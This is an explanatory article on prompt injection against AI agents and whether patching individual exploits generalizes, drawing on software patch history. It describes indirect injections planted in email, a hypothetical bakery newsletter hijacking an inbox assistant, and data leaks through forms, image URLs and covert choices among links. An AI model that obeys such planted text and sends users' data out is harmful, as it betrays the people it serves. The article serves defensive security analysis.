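# Whether fixing individual prompt injection exploits makes AI agents safer

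## Prompt injection, patches and what it means for a fix to generalize

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a large language model makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or the developer's. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and continue it. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read data and take actions, such as opening a web page, searching a mailbox or running code. A successful injection may make an agent send a private file to a stranger, whereas a plain chatbot would just write something it should not.

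The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people pictured a user typing the hostile text directly into the chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described another route, which they called indirect prompt injection. An attacker with no direct access to the victim's system plants text in an email, a web page or a file, and waits for a model to read it while working for someone else. They showed that this worked on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, among other systems.

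Vendors usually respond to a reported exploit by blocking that specific exploit, and researchers have often then found another. Whether these fixes make agents safer depends on how many other exploits each fix also blocks and how many times an attacker can try.

### How the attacker's text gets in

In every agent, an ordinary program assembles the model's input text. The program starts with the developer's instructions, then adds a list of the available tools, the earlier conversation and the user's request. The model then continues the text. If the continuation is a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces an answer.

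Prompt injection can occur whenever a trusted prompt and untrusted text are in the same input. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a trusted prompt to list a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses, followed by the candidate's CV. If the candidate adds a line telling the model to recommend him, the CV contains an instruction where the developer expected only data.

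Developers use tags to divide the single stream of text a model receives into roles such as user and tool, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). The roles are ranked, so a developer's instructions take priority over a user's, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. The model follows this ranking only as far as it has been trained to. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, and has no internal category for "data" or "instruction".

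Ye and colleagues tried to measure how much the tags affect which role a model assigns to text. They trained simple classifiers to read that role from the model's internal activity for each stretch of text. Then they took a conversation about gardening and tagged all of it as the user's words. Despite the tags, the passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. That result came from one conversation and one fairly small model, but a larger test was consistent with it. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion about roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

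Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's mail. One message is a bakery's newsletter, which includes a sentence near the bottom intended for software. It asks assistants to list the bakery first and to send the office's lunch orders, which are in a different message, to a form on the bakery's website. This would do little harm if it worked, but the steps are the same as in a theft.

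| Step | In the inbox | Where a fix could go |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The newsletter arrives with the rest of the mail | A filter holds back suspicious messages |
| Assembly | The assistant's program pastes the new mail in below the user's request | The program marks the mail as data, or strips out whatever looks like an instruction |
| Obedience | The model treats the bakery's sentence as part of its task | The developer trains the model to ignore requests that arrive in mail |
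| Action | The model calls the search tool and finds the lunch orders | The program withholds the search tool, or asks the user first |
| Exit | The assistant submits the orders to the bakery's form | The program refuses web addresses that are not on an approved list |

The newsletter is the entry point, where the attacker's text reaches the model. The web form is the exit channel, through which a hijacked agent sends data out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two similar terms from older security work, "source" and "sink", though a sink can be any capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, whether or not data leaves. Some injections need no exit channel. If the bakery only wants to be listed first in the digest, it doesn't need the agent to send any data out.

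In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted a prompt injection attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, his running log of the subject. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one hostile message led the assistant to send content from dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to a form the attacker controlled. Superhuman issued a fix.

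### Point fixes, root-cause fixes and what lies between

Suppose the vendor learns of the bakery's trick and sets its mail filter to reject any message containing that sentence. This is a point fix, a change that blocks one reported exploit or a narrow group of exploits. It is quick and works against that newsletter. David C warned developers to be wary of this kind of blocking, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

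A root-cause fix removes the condition that makes a whole class of exploits possible. The standard example is the fix for SQL injection, an attack named after the language programs use to query databases. The attacker types a fragment of a database command into a field on a web page, and a careless website pastes it into its own command. Developers adopted parameterised queries instead of continuing to block suspicious fragments. These queries send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database cannot read the text as a command, whatever it contains. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix, though some researchers have built agents on the same idea of separating instructions from data.

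Many fixes are broader than the phrase filter but fall short of parameterised queries, and terms from ordinary software security are useful for describing them. Stone (2021) defined several in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, written for Project Zero, a Google team that studies how attackers exploit unknown flaws. She called a patch correct if it no longer allows any exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive if it applies that fix everywhere it is needed. A patch is complete only when it is both. She complained that vendors often blocked only the path that the reported exploit had taken.

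In the inbox example, the vendor might stop the assistant from submitting web forms. If the assistant can still load an image from an address that the model has written, it can leak the lunch orders by including them in the address. Blocking forms is then an incomplete patch, a fix that stops the reported exploit but leaves the flaw reachable in another way. The image exploit is a variant, a new exploit that relies on the same underlying flaw as an earlier one. Variants also occur outside AI products. Stone (2022) counted 18 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists) in the first half of 2022, and at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched.

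A point fix is narrow by design, but it is an incomplete patch only if it leaves something open. If web forms had been the assistant's only way to send anything out, a narrow ban on forms would have closed the leak completely, although the bakery would still have been at the top of the digest.

"Bypass" and "variant" also overlap only partly. A bypass gets past a particular fix, while a variant shares a flaw with an earlier exploit. The image exploit is both. If the vendor also sells an unpatched calendar assistant with the same weakness, an exploit against it is a variant but not a bypass, because there is no fix to get past. Someone who steals an administrator's password and turns off the form ban has bypassed the fix without finding a variant.

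Stone recommended that vendors do variant analysis and patch analysis before they call a patch finished. Variant analysis is a search for other instances of a known flaw, which here means listing every feature through which the assistant can contact an outside address. Patch analysis checks the proposed fix against the root cause, ideally with help from whoever reported the flaw. Both require knowing the root cause. With prompt injection there are at least two candidates, the model's failure to keep data and instructions apart and the product's ability to send data out, and a vendor can fix the second without fixing the first.

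### Three ways a fix can generalize

Saying that a fix "generalizes" may mean that it still works when the attack is reworded, that it protects the rest of the product, or that it protects other products. A fix can do one of these without doing the others.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection, which differ in how well they generalize to new wording. The model may reject the instructions because they came from a tool and so carry no authority, which works however they are phrased. Or it may match the text to attacks from its training, which fails when the phrasing is unfamiliar. Both produce the same results on a test made of familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues believe current defenses rely mostly on matching, and they cite models with near-perfect benchmark scores that skilled human attackers still broke almost every time.

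New wording can also differ from the original a little or a lot. The bakery can change a few capital letters, or it can drop the blunt request and pose as the office manager confirming a catering procedure that everybody agreed on last week. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble the second kind, relying more on deception than on direct commands. A filter then has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. The degree of difference also matters when counting attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research on automated attack tools that reuse a successful trick on task after task. One tool satisfied its own check for variety by changing capitals or adding irrelevant text. A fix that blocks a thousand such strings may therefore cover only three or four distinct ideas.

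A fix may also cover only part of a product. The inbox assistant probably also reads attachments, calendar invites and shared documents, and it may be able to load images, open links and send replies. A filter on incoming mail does nothing about a calendar invite. A check on outgoing data covers more, because it works the same way whatever the attacker wrote and wherever he wrote it. One such check, OpenAI's Safe Url, is designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and then either asks the user or blocks the transmission. OpenAI uses it in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its Deep Research tool, but it doesn't protect outgoing channels where it hasn't been installed.

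Even when training makes a model resistant to prompt injection in one setting, the model may remain vulnerable in another. VentureBeat's review of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.6 reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

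Attacks carry over to other companies' products more easily than fixes do. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic used a benchmark of 1,130 injections that its builders had selected because they transferred well between models. A rule that one vendor adds to its mail assistant applies only to that assistant. Retraining a model affects every product that runs on the new version, but a competitor's customers don't benefit unless the competitor does the same work.

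### What repeated attempts do to a fix

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and n the number of independent attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Testers estimate q by running many attempts and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The following example applies the formula to an agent against which 1 in 100 attempts succeeds.

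| Situation | q | n | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 1% | 100 | 63% |
| A fix removes 5% of successful attempts | 0.95% | 100 | 62% |
| A fix removes 90% of successful attempts | 0.1% | 100 | about 10% |
| The 90% fix, but the attacker tries ten times as often | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |

A fix that blocks 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded barely reduces the risk. A fix that blocks 90% helps much more, but when the chance of success per attempt is small, an attacker can restore the original risk by making about ten times as many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of getting in. The 90% fix cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1% and raises that number to 693. This is a real obstacle to someone who writes each email by hand, but a minor one to someone with a mailing list. The attempts can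 also be spread across many victims. Anthropic points out that a single piece of text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page.

Anthropic's own figures show a pattern similar to the 90% row. The company tested its models in 40 coding scenarios against Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Claude Opus 5, a drop of 92%. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt fell from 23 to 13, a drop of 43%. Both figures describe the same improvement, but a company has reason to publicize the first because it shows a larger drop.

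All of this assumes that attempts are independent, so that a failure on one try doesn't change the odds on the next. That is rarely true, and how much a point fix helps depends on it. Suppose tests show an attack success rate of 1%. That could mean every attempt has a 1% chance of success. Blocking one trick then changes almost nothing, because an attacker who tries 99 others still succeeds about 63% of the time. The same 1% rate could also mean that one of the attacker's 100 tricks always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who tries each trick once is then certain to succeed, but a point fix against the one that works stops them completely.

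In tests, repeating an attack helps, but less than it would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, because some targets are weaker than others. Anthropic made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of them succeeded. At that rate, independent attempts would have produced at least one success in about 67% of scenarios, or 27 of the 40. Anthropic found 13, so the successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios. An older model shows the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten and 99% within 100.

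It can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from failed attempts raises q over time, so no fixed value is accurate. Anthropic fairly notes that its test gives the attacker advantages, since real attackers seldom know exactly which system they are targeting, and each extra attempt raises the chance that somebody notices.

Long runs of failed attacks need the same careful interpretation. In a challenge that Willison reported in June 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and extract a secret from it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed. If those attempts were independent, q was very probably below 0.05%. That is impressive, but at 0.05% an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,400 tries. Willison also cautioned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.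 The 6,000 failures give a decent estimate of q for the kind of people who entered, but a poor one for much more skilled attackers.

The formula doesn't measure harm, which depends on what the agent can reach. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Willison lists three conditions that data theft requires: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the injection succeeds. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, addresses the last condition by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI states that the mode does not keep injections out of the material ChatGPT processes, and that they can still affect the accuracy of an answer. An inbox assistant with that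 kind of restriction might well put the bakery at the top of the digest, but it would have much more trouble sending the lunch orders out.

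## What ordinary software shows about incomplete patches

Makers of browsers, operating systems and other ordinary software have been fixing security flaws one at a time for decades. Their record can help show how often attackers can get around a fix for prompt injection, and whether attackers eventually run short of flaws if vendors keep fixing them. The comparison is limited because a programmer can usually point to the faulty lines in a browser, but nobody can point to the part of a language model that makes it follow instructions in a stranger's email.

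### Attackers go back to patched flaws

The best-known figures come from Google's Project Zero. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, wrote that the purpose of tracking zero-days is to make them more costly and difficult for attackers. A good patch does this by forcing an attacker to find a new flaw, study unfamiliar code and work out a new method.

Many patches have not had that effect. Stone found that six of the 24 zero-days that defenders detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already public. For some of them, the attacker only had to change a line or two of code. Stone counted at least nine variants in the first half of 2022, including four of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021. According to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), 17 of the 41 zero-days in all of 2022 (41%) were variants, eight of them variants of flaws that attackers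 had exploited in 2020 or 2021.

Worse patches are one possible reason for the rise from 25% to 41%. Google lists others, such as defenders getting better at recognizing variants, and thinks several causes probably contributed.

Some variants don't come from a bad patch. In 2013, developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser. A change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers exploited the flaw in 2022. In another case, Apple and Microsoft had each inherited the same font software from Adobe more than 20 years earlier. Microsoft fixed a flaw in its copy in 2015, and attackers exploited a very similar one in Apple's copy in 2020. Stone was unsure whether anyone could have expected Apple to pick up that fix. Microsoft's patch protected its own customers, but it may also have shown attackers what to look for in Apple's version.

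Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. They did not separate variants from new flaws, so their counts can't be used to update the 41% figure.

### Four exploits of the same kind of flaw

Between December 2018 and January 2020, one group of attackers exploited Internet Explorer four times using nearly the same flaw. The flaw was in JScript, an old component that runs scripts in web pages and was still enabled by default in Internet Explorer 11. JScript's garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a script no longer needs, failed to track some variables that were still in use. A script could therefore keep using memory that the collector had already reclaimed, and an attacker could use this to take control of the browser.

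Each flaw has its own CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| Date | Flaw | What the collector failed to track | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | CVE-2018-8653 | One variable, during one kind of function call | Microsoft issued a patch, and the group came back nine months later |
| September 2019 | CVE-2019-1367 | A function's list of arguments | Microsoft's patch failed to stop the original exploit |
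| November 2019 | CVE-2019-1429 | The same list, reached through a different function | A further patch dealt with this variant and the failed fix |
| January 2020 | CVE-2020-0674 | Arguments that a function refers to by name | Microsoft issued a patch, but a related flaw remained |
| April 2020 | CVE-2020-0968 | A temporary piece of text | Microsoft patched this one too |

The attackers used the same exploitation method all four times, which Stone compared to "plug and play". MIT Technology Review's *Google says it's too easy for hackers to find new security flaws* counts five exploited flaws. The difference is the April 2020 flaw, which Microsoft first listed as exploited and a day later as not exploited.

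The September 2019 patch was worse than a typical incomplete patch because it didn't stop the exploit that had prompted it. This still happens. Mascellino (2026), in *Zyxel Switch Patch Missed Flaw Behind Wave of Attacks*, reported that a June 2026 patch for a line of network switches did not block the exploit that attackers used against 996 of the switches.

Each of the other patches in the Internet Explorer series forced the attackers to modify their exploit before they could attack an updated machine again. But the modification was small, and they already had everything else they needed. Stone argued that a comprehensive fix in 2018 would have made them work harder or look for a different flaw.

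Fixes stay narrow partly because companies reward speed. Stone told MIT Technology Review that security teams have limited time and often check only the vulnerability in front of them. John Simpson, a researcher at the security firm Trend Micro, described vendors that had fixed one line of code and left the same type of flaw on the next. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, told Hurley (2022) that companies would rather assign engineers to the next version of a product than to repairing the last one. However, taking longer also has a risk, because attackers can keep using the known exploit while a vendor spends another month looking for variants.

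### How to find out what a patch has missed

Stone recommends that vendors begin with root cause analysis, finding the mistake that makes an exploit possible rather than the route one exploit took. FreeType, a widely used library for displaying fonts, shows the difference. In 2014 a Project Zero researcher reported that an oversized image inside a font could overflow the memory allocated for it. FreeType's developers added a limit on the image's height and width. By 2020, however, the library was applying that limit to shortened copies of the height and width, so an image could appear small in the copies and still be large when the library read it into memory. Attackers exploited this, and the developers fixed it by moving the check a few lines earlier and applying it to the original numbers. Stone concluded that checking the original numbers in 2014 would have prevented both attacks.

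Once a vendor knows the root cause, variant analysis can quickly find many related flaws. In June 2022, Jann Horn of Project Zero heard a colleague describe an exploited flaw in the software that controls Arm's Mali graphics chips, which many Android phones use. He read the same software and found five more exploitable flaws within three weeks. His colleague Ian Beer wrote that, according to several sources, some of them matched exploits already on sale to attackers. Arm fixed all five by August. But when Project Zero later tested its own Mali phones, all of them were still vulnerable because the phone makers had not yet passed on the fixes.

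Patch analysis can catch a fix that has missed the root cause. In 2020 Microsoft patched a flaw in a Windows printing component that let an attacker choose the memory addresses that the component copied data from and to. After the patch, the attacker had to supply offsets, which are distances from a fixed starting point, instead of the addresses themselves. Stone examined the patch and found that it only changed how an attacker would trigger the flaw. She told Microsoft in September 2020, and in January 2021 it released a more complete patch, which checks that every copy stays inside the memory belonging to the message.

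Even a careful second patch can go wrong. Google's Chrome developers patched a flaw in November 2019 by adding a check for one problematic value. They assumed that a quantity would stay the same while a loop ran, but a script could change it partway through. Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero noticed this in February 2020, and the developers responded with a stricter patch, which introduced another vulnerability.

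Stone also recommends exploit technique analysis, the study of what the attacker does after triggering the flaw. Vendors do this less often than they patch flaws. It might have been the most valuable step in the Internet Explorer series, since only the attackers' technique stayed the same throughout. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to examine how the hijacked agent got the data out, as well as the hostile email.

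### How often patches fail

Project Zero's figures come only from exploits that defenders detected and disclosed. They measure how often those exploits use variants of earlier flaws, but not what share of patches fail, because they leave out every patched flaw that nobody attacked again. Suppose, for example, that vendors patch 1,000 flaws and 70 of the patches are incomplete. Attackers then exploit 41 flaws, 17 left by the incomplete patches and 24 unrelated to any earlier flaw. Variants would make up 41% of the exploited flaws, even though 93% of the patches worked.

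Estimating how often patches fail requires following a large set of them over time. Li and Paxson (2017) did this in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, which covered more than 3,000 flaws in 682 open-source projects. They looked for flaws whose fix had needed more than one change to the code, and excluded those where developers made all the changes within 24 hours, which suggested a single fix delivered in pieces. That left 440 flaws, or 14.2% of the total. Li and Paxson read through a random 50 of these and judged that the original fix had been incomplete in 26. Applying that proportion to all 440 gives an estimate that about 7% of security fixes are incomplete. By the same method, about 5% introduce a new error.

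With a sample of only 50, the true share of incomplete fixes could be anywhere from about 5% to 9% from sampling error alone. The estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high. Li and Paxson could connect a later change to an earlier fix only if the developers mentioned the connection, and some recent patches had not been out long enough for anyone to discover that they were incomplete.

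Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, found a similar figure using an automated method. Of 8,100 security patches, 476 (5.9%) needed a supplementary patch. They confirmed that 239 of those could have led to further security problems without one.

The Zero Day Initiative's figure is higher. Childs told Hurley that 10% to 20% of the flaws the program buys result from faulty or incomplete patches. This figure doesn't measure the share of issued patches that fail. Researchers who sell flaws have good reason to look at recent patches, because they can learn from a patch where a flaw was and how the developer tried to close it. The program's managers also believe that patches are getting worse. In *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, Gorenc (2022) announced that the program would give vendors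 30 to 90 days to repair a failed patch before publishing the flaw, instead of the usual 120.

So most patches in ordinary software probably work, at least as far as anyone has noticed. The failures matter disproportionately because attackers seek them out and users don't know about them. In Li and Paxson's sample, the typical incomplete fix took about six months to correct. Woo and colleagues found that for 84.6% of the unreliable patches, public vulnerability reports did not mention that a further patch was necessary, so someone who had installed the original would have had good reason to think the problem was fixed.

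Failed patches can also discourage people from installing later ones. In TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative seeing an increase in failed patches* (2022), Childs recalled that Microsoft's patch for the Windows flaw PrintNightmare was easy for attackers to bypass and stopped many printers from working. A year later, some administrators were still reluctant to install updates that affected printing.

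### Patches that list bad inputs

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Terra Security, searched every published CVE record and every GitHub-reviewed security advisory for cases in which a later notice described an earlier fix as incomplete or open to bypass. Markovic (2026) reports in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* that Yomtov found broken fixes especially common for types of flaw that developers usually handle with a blocklist. A blocklist permits everything it doesn't name, so an attacker needs only one bad input that the developer didn't think of.

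Roundcube, an open-source email program, had a flaw that let an attacker make the server request addresses inside a private network. In March 2026 its developers blocked links to private addresses. Their check missed other ways of writing those addresses, as well as domain names that lead to them. The developers closed those gaps through fixes for three more CVEs, in May, July and August. Woo and colleagues describe an older case in Electron, a tool for building desktop applications. In 2018 its developers tried to block certain dangerous links with a list, but attackers could get past it because of how it handled capital and lowercase letters.

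These blocklists failed even though the inputs were web addresses, which follow strict rules. A developer can at least work out every way of writing an address, or convert all addresses to one standard form before checking them. A vendor that tries to block prompt injections by listing suspicious phrases is applying the same kind of fix to English, which has much looser rules and no such standard form.

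### What AI has changed

Broken fixes were rare and their rate was steady for years, according to Yomtov. In 2026, the share of open-source fixes on GitHub that someone later reported as broken rose about eightfold. *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'* (Kobie, 2026) notes that the jump came in the spring, around the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models with strong security skills. Terra Security did not attribute the rise directly to AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI at first gave only approved partners access to the models.

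It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from worse patches and how much from more people checking them. Yomtov also found that fixes for flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities turn out to be broken about four times as often as the same vendors' other fixes. Yomtov attributes this to more people studying the patches for exploited flaws, which suggests that checking strongly affects how many broken fixes are found. If AI lets many more people study many more patches, reports of broken fixes will rise even if developers are no more careless than before.

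Variant analysis suits language models because a known flaw gives them something specific to look for. In November 2024, researchers at Google's Big Sleep project reported that they had given a model recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related flaws that might remain. The model found an exploitable one, and SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. A vendor can now run this kind of search on every patch before shipping it. Yomtov similarly advises developers to search the changes in their own fix before an attacker does.

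Attackers can read the same changes. In Li and Paxson's data, developers had put fixes for more than half of the flaws in public code repositories over a week before the flaws were announced. Even without AI, researchers sometimes offered Gorenc's program a bypass within hours of a patch, he told TechTarget in 2022. AI reduces the effort of studying patches for weaknesses to exploit, so attackers should be able to do this for products that nobody previously had time to examine. Google has reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

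Defenders therefore get to use the model first only if they look for variants before releasing a patch. Releasing a narrow patch and waiting for reports gives attackers a description of the flaw and the means to search for more. In February 2026, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that a hacking group called APT28 was already exploiting. The security firm Akamai found a way around the patch, Microsoft fixed the bypass in April, and the bypass was also added to the government's list of exploited flaws, as Markovic reports.

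### Whether attackers run out of flaws

Complete patches would still achieve little if there were always another flaw to find. Eric Rescorla raised this possibility in "Is finding security holes a good idea?" (2005). Finding and fixing flaws costs a lot of money, and announcing them helps criminals attack unpatched machines. The effort is worthwhile only if it leaves attackers with fewer flaws to find. Rescorla examined how often people found new vulnerabilities in various programs as they aged. If the flaws were running out, discoveries should have become less frequent, but he could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for long periods.

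Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found more encouraging evidence in "Milk or Wine" (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD. They traced each vulnerability reported over seven and a half years and 15 versions to the date its code entered the system. This let them separate old flaws from ones that arrived with new code, which a simple count of discoveries mixes together. Flaws present from the start of the study made up 62% of the total, and people reported them less often over time. The decline was slow, however, and the median lifetime of these flaws was at least 2.6 years.

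The two results are compatible, because Rescorla could not detect a decline in his data, while Ozment and Schechter found one by looking more closely at a single system. Li and Paxson point out that OpenBSD's developers emphasize secure coding, so other products may improve more slowly or not at all. Later code introduced the remaining 38% of OpenBSD's reported flaws, and a vendor that adds features quickly can create flaws as fast as it removes them.

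The number of zero-days also doesn't show whether the supply of flaws is shrinking. It has stayed between 60 and 100 a year since 2021, but Google warns against using the count as a measure of security. The count rises when detection improves. It also rises when security improves, if attackers then need several flaws to do what they used to do with one. It falls when flaws become scarce, but also when attackers find that phishing works just as well.

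Suppose a product has N flaws, all equally easy to find, and an attacker secretly holds an exploit for one of them. A defender's fix hurts this attacker only if the defender has rediscovered the same flaw. If defenders fix k of the N flaws in a year, the chance that they fix the attacker's is k/N.

| Flaws in the product (N) | Fixed in a year (k) | Chance that the attacker loses the exploit |
|---|---|---|
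| 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

Two studies from 2017 estimated this chance and got different answers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation used data from a private source on more than 200 zero-day exploits, and estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile in a given year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software including browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

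Much of the gap probably comes from the two studies measuring different sets of flaws. The RAND exploits belonged to skilled people who wanted flaws that others would miss. Herr and colleagues used records of flaws reported to vendors by people who often use similar tools and look in similar places. The RAND figure is probably the better guide to what a well-funded attacker would lose, and the Herr figure to what ordinary researchers find.

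In the simple model above, RAND's 5.7% would mean that a product has about 18 times as many flaws as its defenders fix in a year. The 15% to 20% estimate would mean about five to seven times as many, so neither figure suggests an endless supply. But real flaws differ greatly in how easy they are to find, so two people may find the same easy flaw while thousands of obscure ones remain. Google believes that such collisions have become more common and attributes this partly to researchers getting the same ideas from the same published work. A high rate of rediscovery therefore shows that fixes are taking exploits away from attackers, but not that few flaws are left.

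### When flaws are few and when they are practically unlimited

If a product has few flaws, fixing them one by one works. Each fix removes a noticeable share of the remaining flaws and has a fair chance of disabling an exploit that somebody is keeping secret. An incomplete patch wastes a chance to permanently remove one of those few flaws. Variant analysis, the search for similar flaws, is worthwhile because it may eventually find all that remain. New code is the main threat to progress because it can add flaws, so a vendor might reasonably slow down its releases.

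If flaws are practically unlimited, fixing even a thousand leaves almost as many to find. Fixing one can still be worthwhile when attackers are using it, because the fix stops that attack and any copies of it, but it doesn't make the next flaw much harder to find. When flaws are this plentiful, looking for ones that nobody is exploiting has little value in itself, and publishing them may do harm if users are slow to update. In July 2022 a researcher reported another flaw in Arm's Mali software to Android's security team. Arm released a fix in October, Google found attackers exploiting the flaw in November, and Android did not include the fix until April 2023.

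If the supply of flaws is unlimited, a vendor has to make them harder to use or remove the conditions that produce them, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection. Apple did this with iMessage after a Project Zero researcher showed in 2019 that a message could take over an iPhone without its owner touching anything. According to MIT Technology Review, Apple isolated message processing from the rest of the phone and made attackers wait between repeated attempts, so that an exploit that had taken minutes could take hours or days. The delay reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make, which matters for the same reason in prompt injection. These changes did not stop every attack, and at the end of 2021 researchers at Citizen Lab captured another iMessage exploit that needed no action from the phone's owner.

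Browsers may be a more lasting success. They accounted for 26 of the 69 zero-days that defenders detected in 2021, but less than 10% of the 90 detected in 2025. Charrier and colleagues think this suggests that the browser makers' broader defenses are working, though they add that attackers have also become better at hiding. Operating systems' share of zero-days rose to 44%. Attackers seem to have moved some of their effort to easier targets, which helps browser users more than everyone else.

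The protection a patch gives depends on how much work the next exploit takes, as well as on how many flaws remain. If every exploit takes a specialist six months to build, patching gives some protection even when the supply of flaws is unlimited. The Internet Explorer attackers needed to change only a few lines, so each patch made little extra work for them. Rewording a prompt injection can take even less effort, because the attacker can write it in plain English and doesn't need to understand the model's code.

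Attackers can word a malicious email in a practically unlimited number of ways, so blocking the wordings one at a time should do little to protect the people who receive the next one. But an email assistant has a limited number of exit channels, the features that can contact an outside address, and its vendor can list them all. Patching one removes a real share of those left, provided that the patch closes the channel completely and nobody adds a new one in the next release.

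## Leaks through links in ChatGPT and Claude, 2023 to 2026

Nearly every AI assistant can open web addresses, and each request for an address could leak data. OpenAI has restricted which addresses ChatGPT can open since 2023, and Anthropic has done the same for Claude since at least September 2025. The fixes have followed a publicly visible pattern in which the vendor changed a rule, researchers found what the new rule still allowed, and the vendor tightened it again. These rules are designed to limit what the model can send out after a prompt injection succeeds, not to stop the injection itself. They are based on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes take over the model.

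### How opening a link sends data out

A browser that opens a page sends the page's full address to the site that hosts it, and sites commonly log these addresses. The sender can fill much of an address with almost any text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can therefore try to make a model request an address on the attacker's site that contains a private detail, such as the title of a document. The attacker then reads the detail in the site's log, even if no page comes back.

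The user may notice nothing, because an assistant can load an address in the background to display an image or preview a link. Restricting the assistant's web tool to reading pages, so that it cannot submit forms, does not help much because reading a page still sends a request containing the address.

Data can also leak when the model writes nothing into the address. Suppose an attacker's site has two pages, and the hostile text tells the model to open one if the user's mailbox contains a job offer and the other if it doesn't. Neither address contains private data, but the attacker learns the answer from which page the model opens. The blogger dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, calls this a covert channel, the computer scientist Butler Lampson's 1973 term for a path that nobody designed to carry information. A choice among M addresses can carry up to log₂ M bits. With 36 addresses, one for each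 letter and digit, that is about 5.2 bits, or one character per request.

Developers can fairly easily stop a model from writing private text into a URL. Most of the problems since 2023 have come from letting the model choose among existing URLs.

### OpenAI's first link check

In early April 2023, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak conversations through images. ChatGPT displayed images from any address at the time. A successful injection could make the model write an image address that contained parts of the conversation, and the user's browser sent them to the attacker when it loaded the image, without the user clicking on anything. OpenAI had no bug bounty program then, and Rehberger recalled in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that the company showed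 little interest in fixing the problem. Microsoft had the same problem in Bing Chat, and in May 2023 it stopped the chat page from loading outside images in general.

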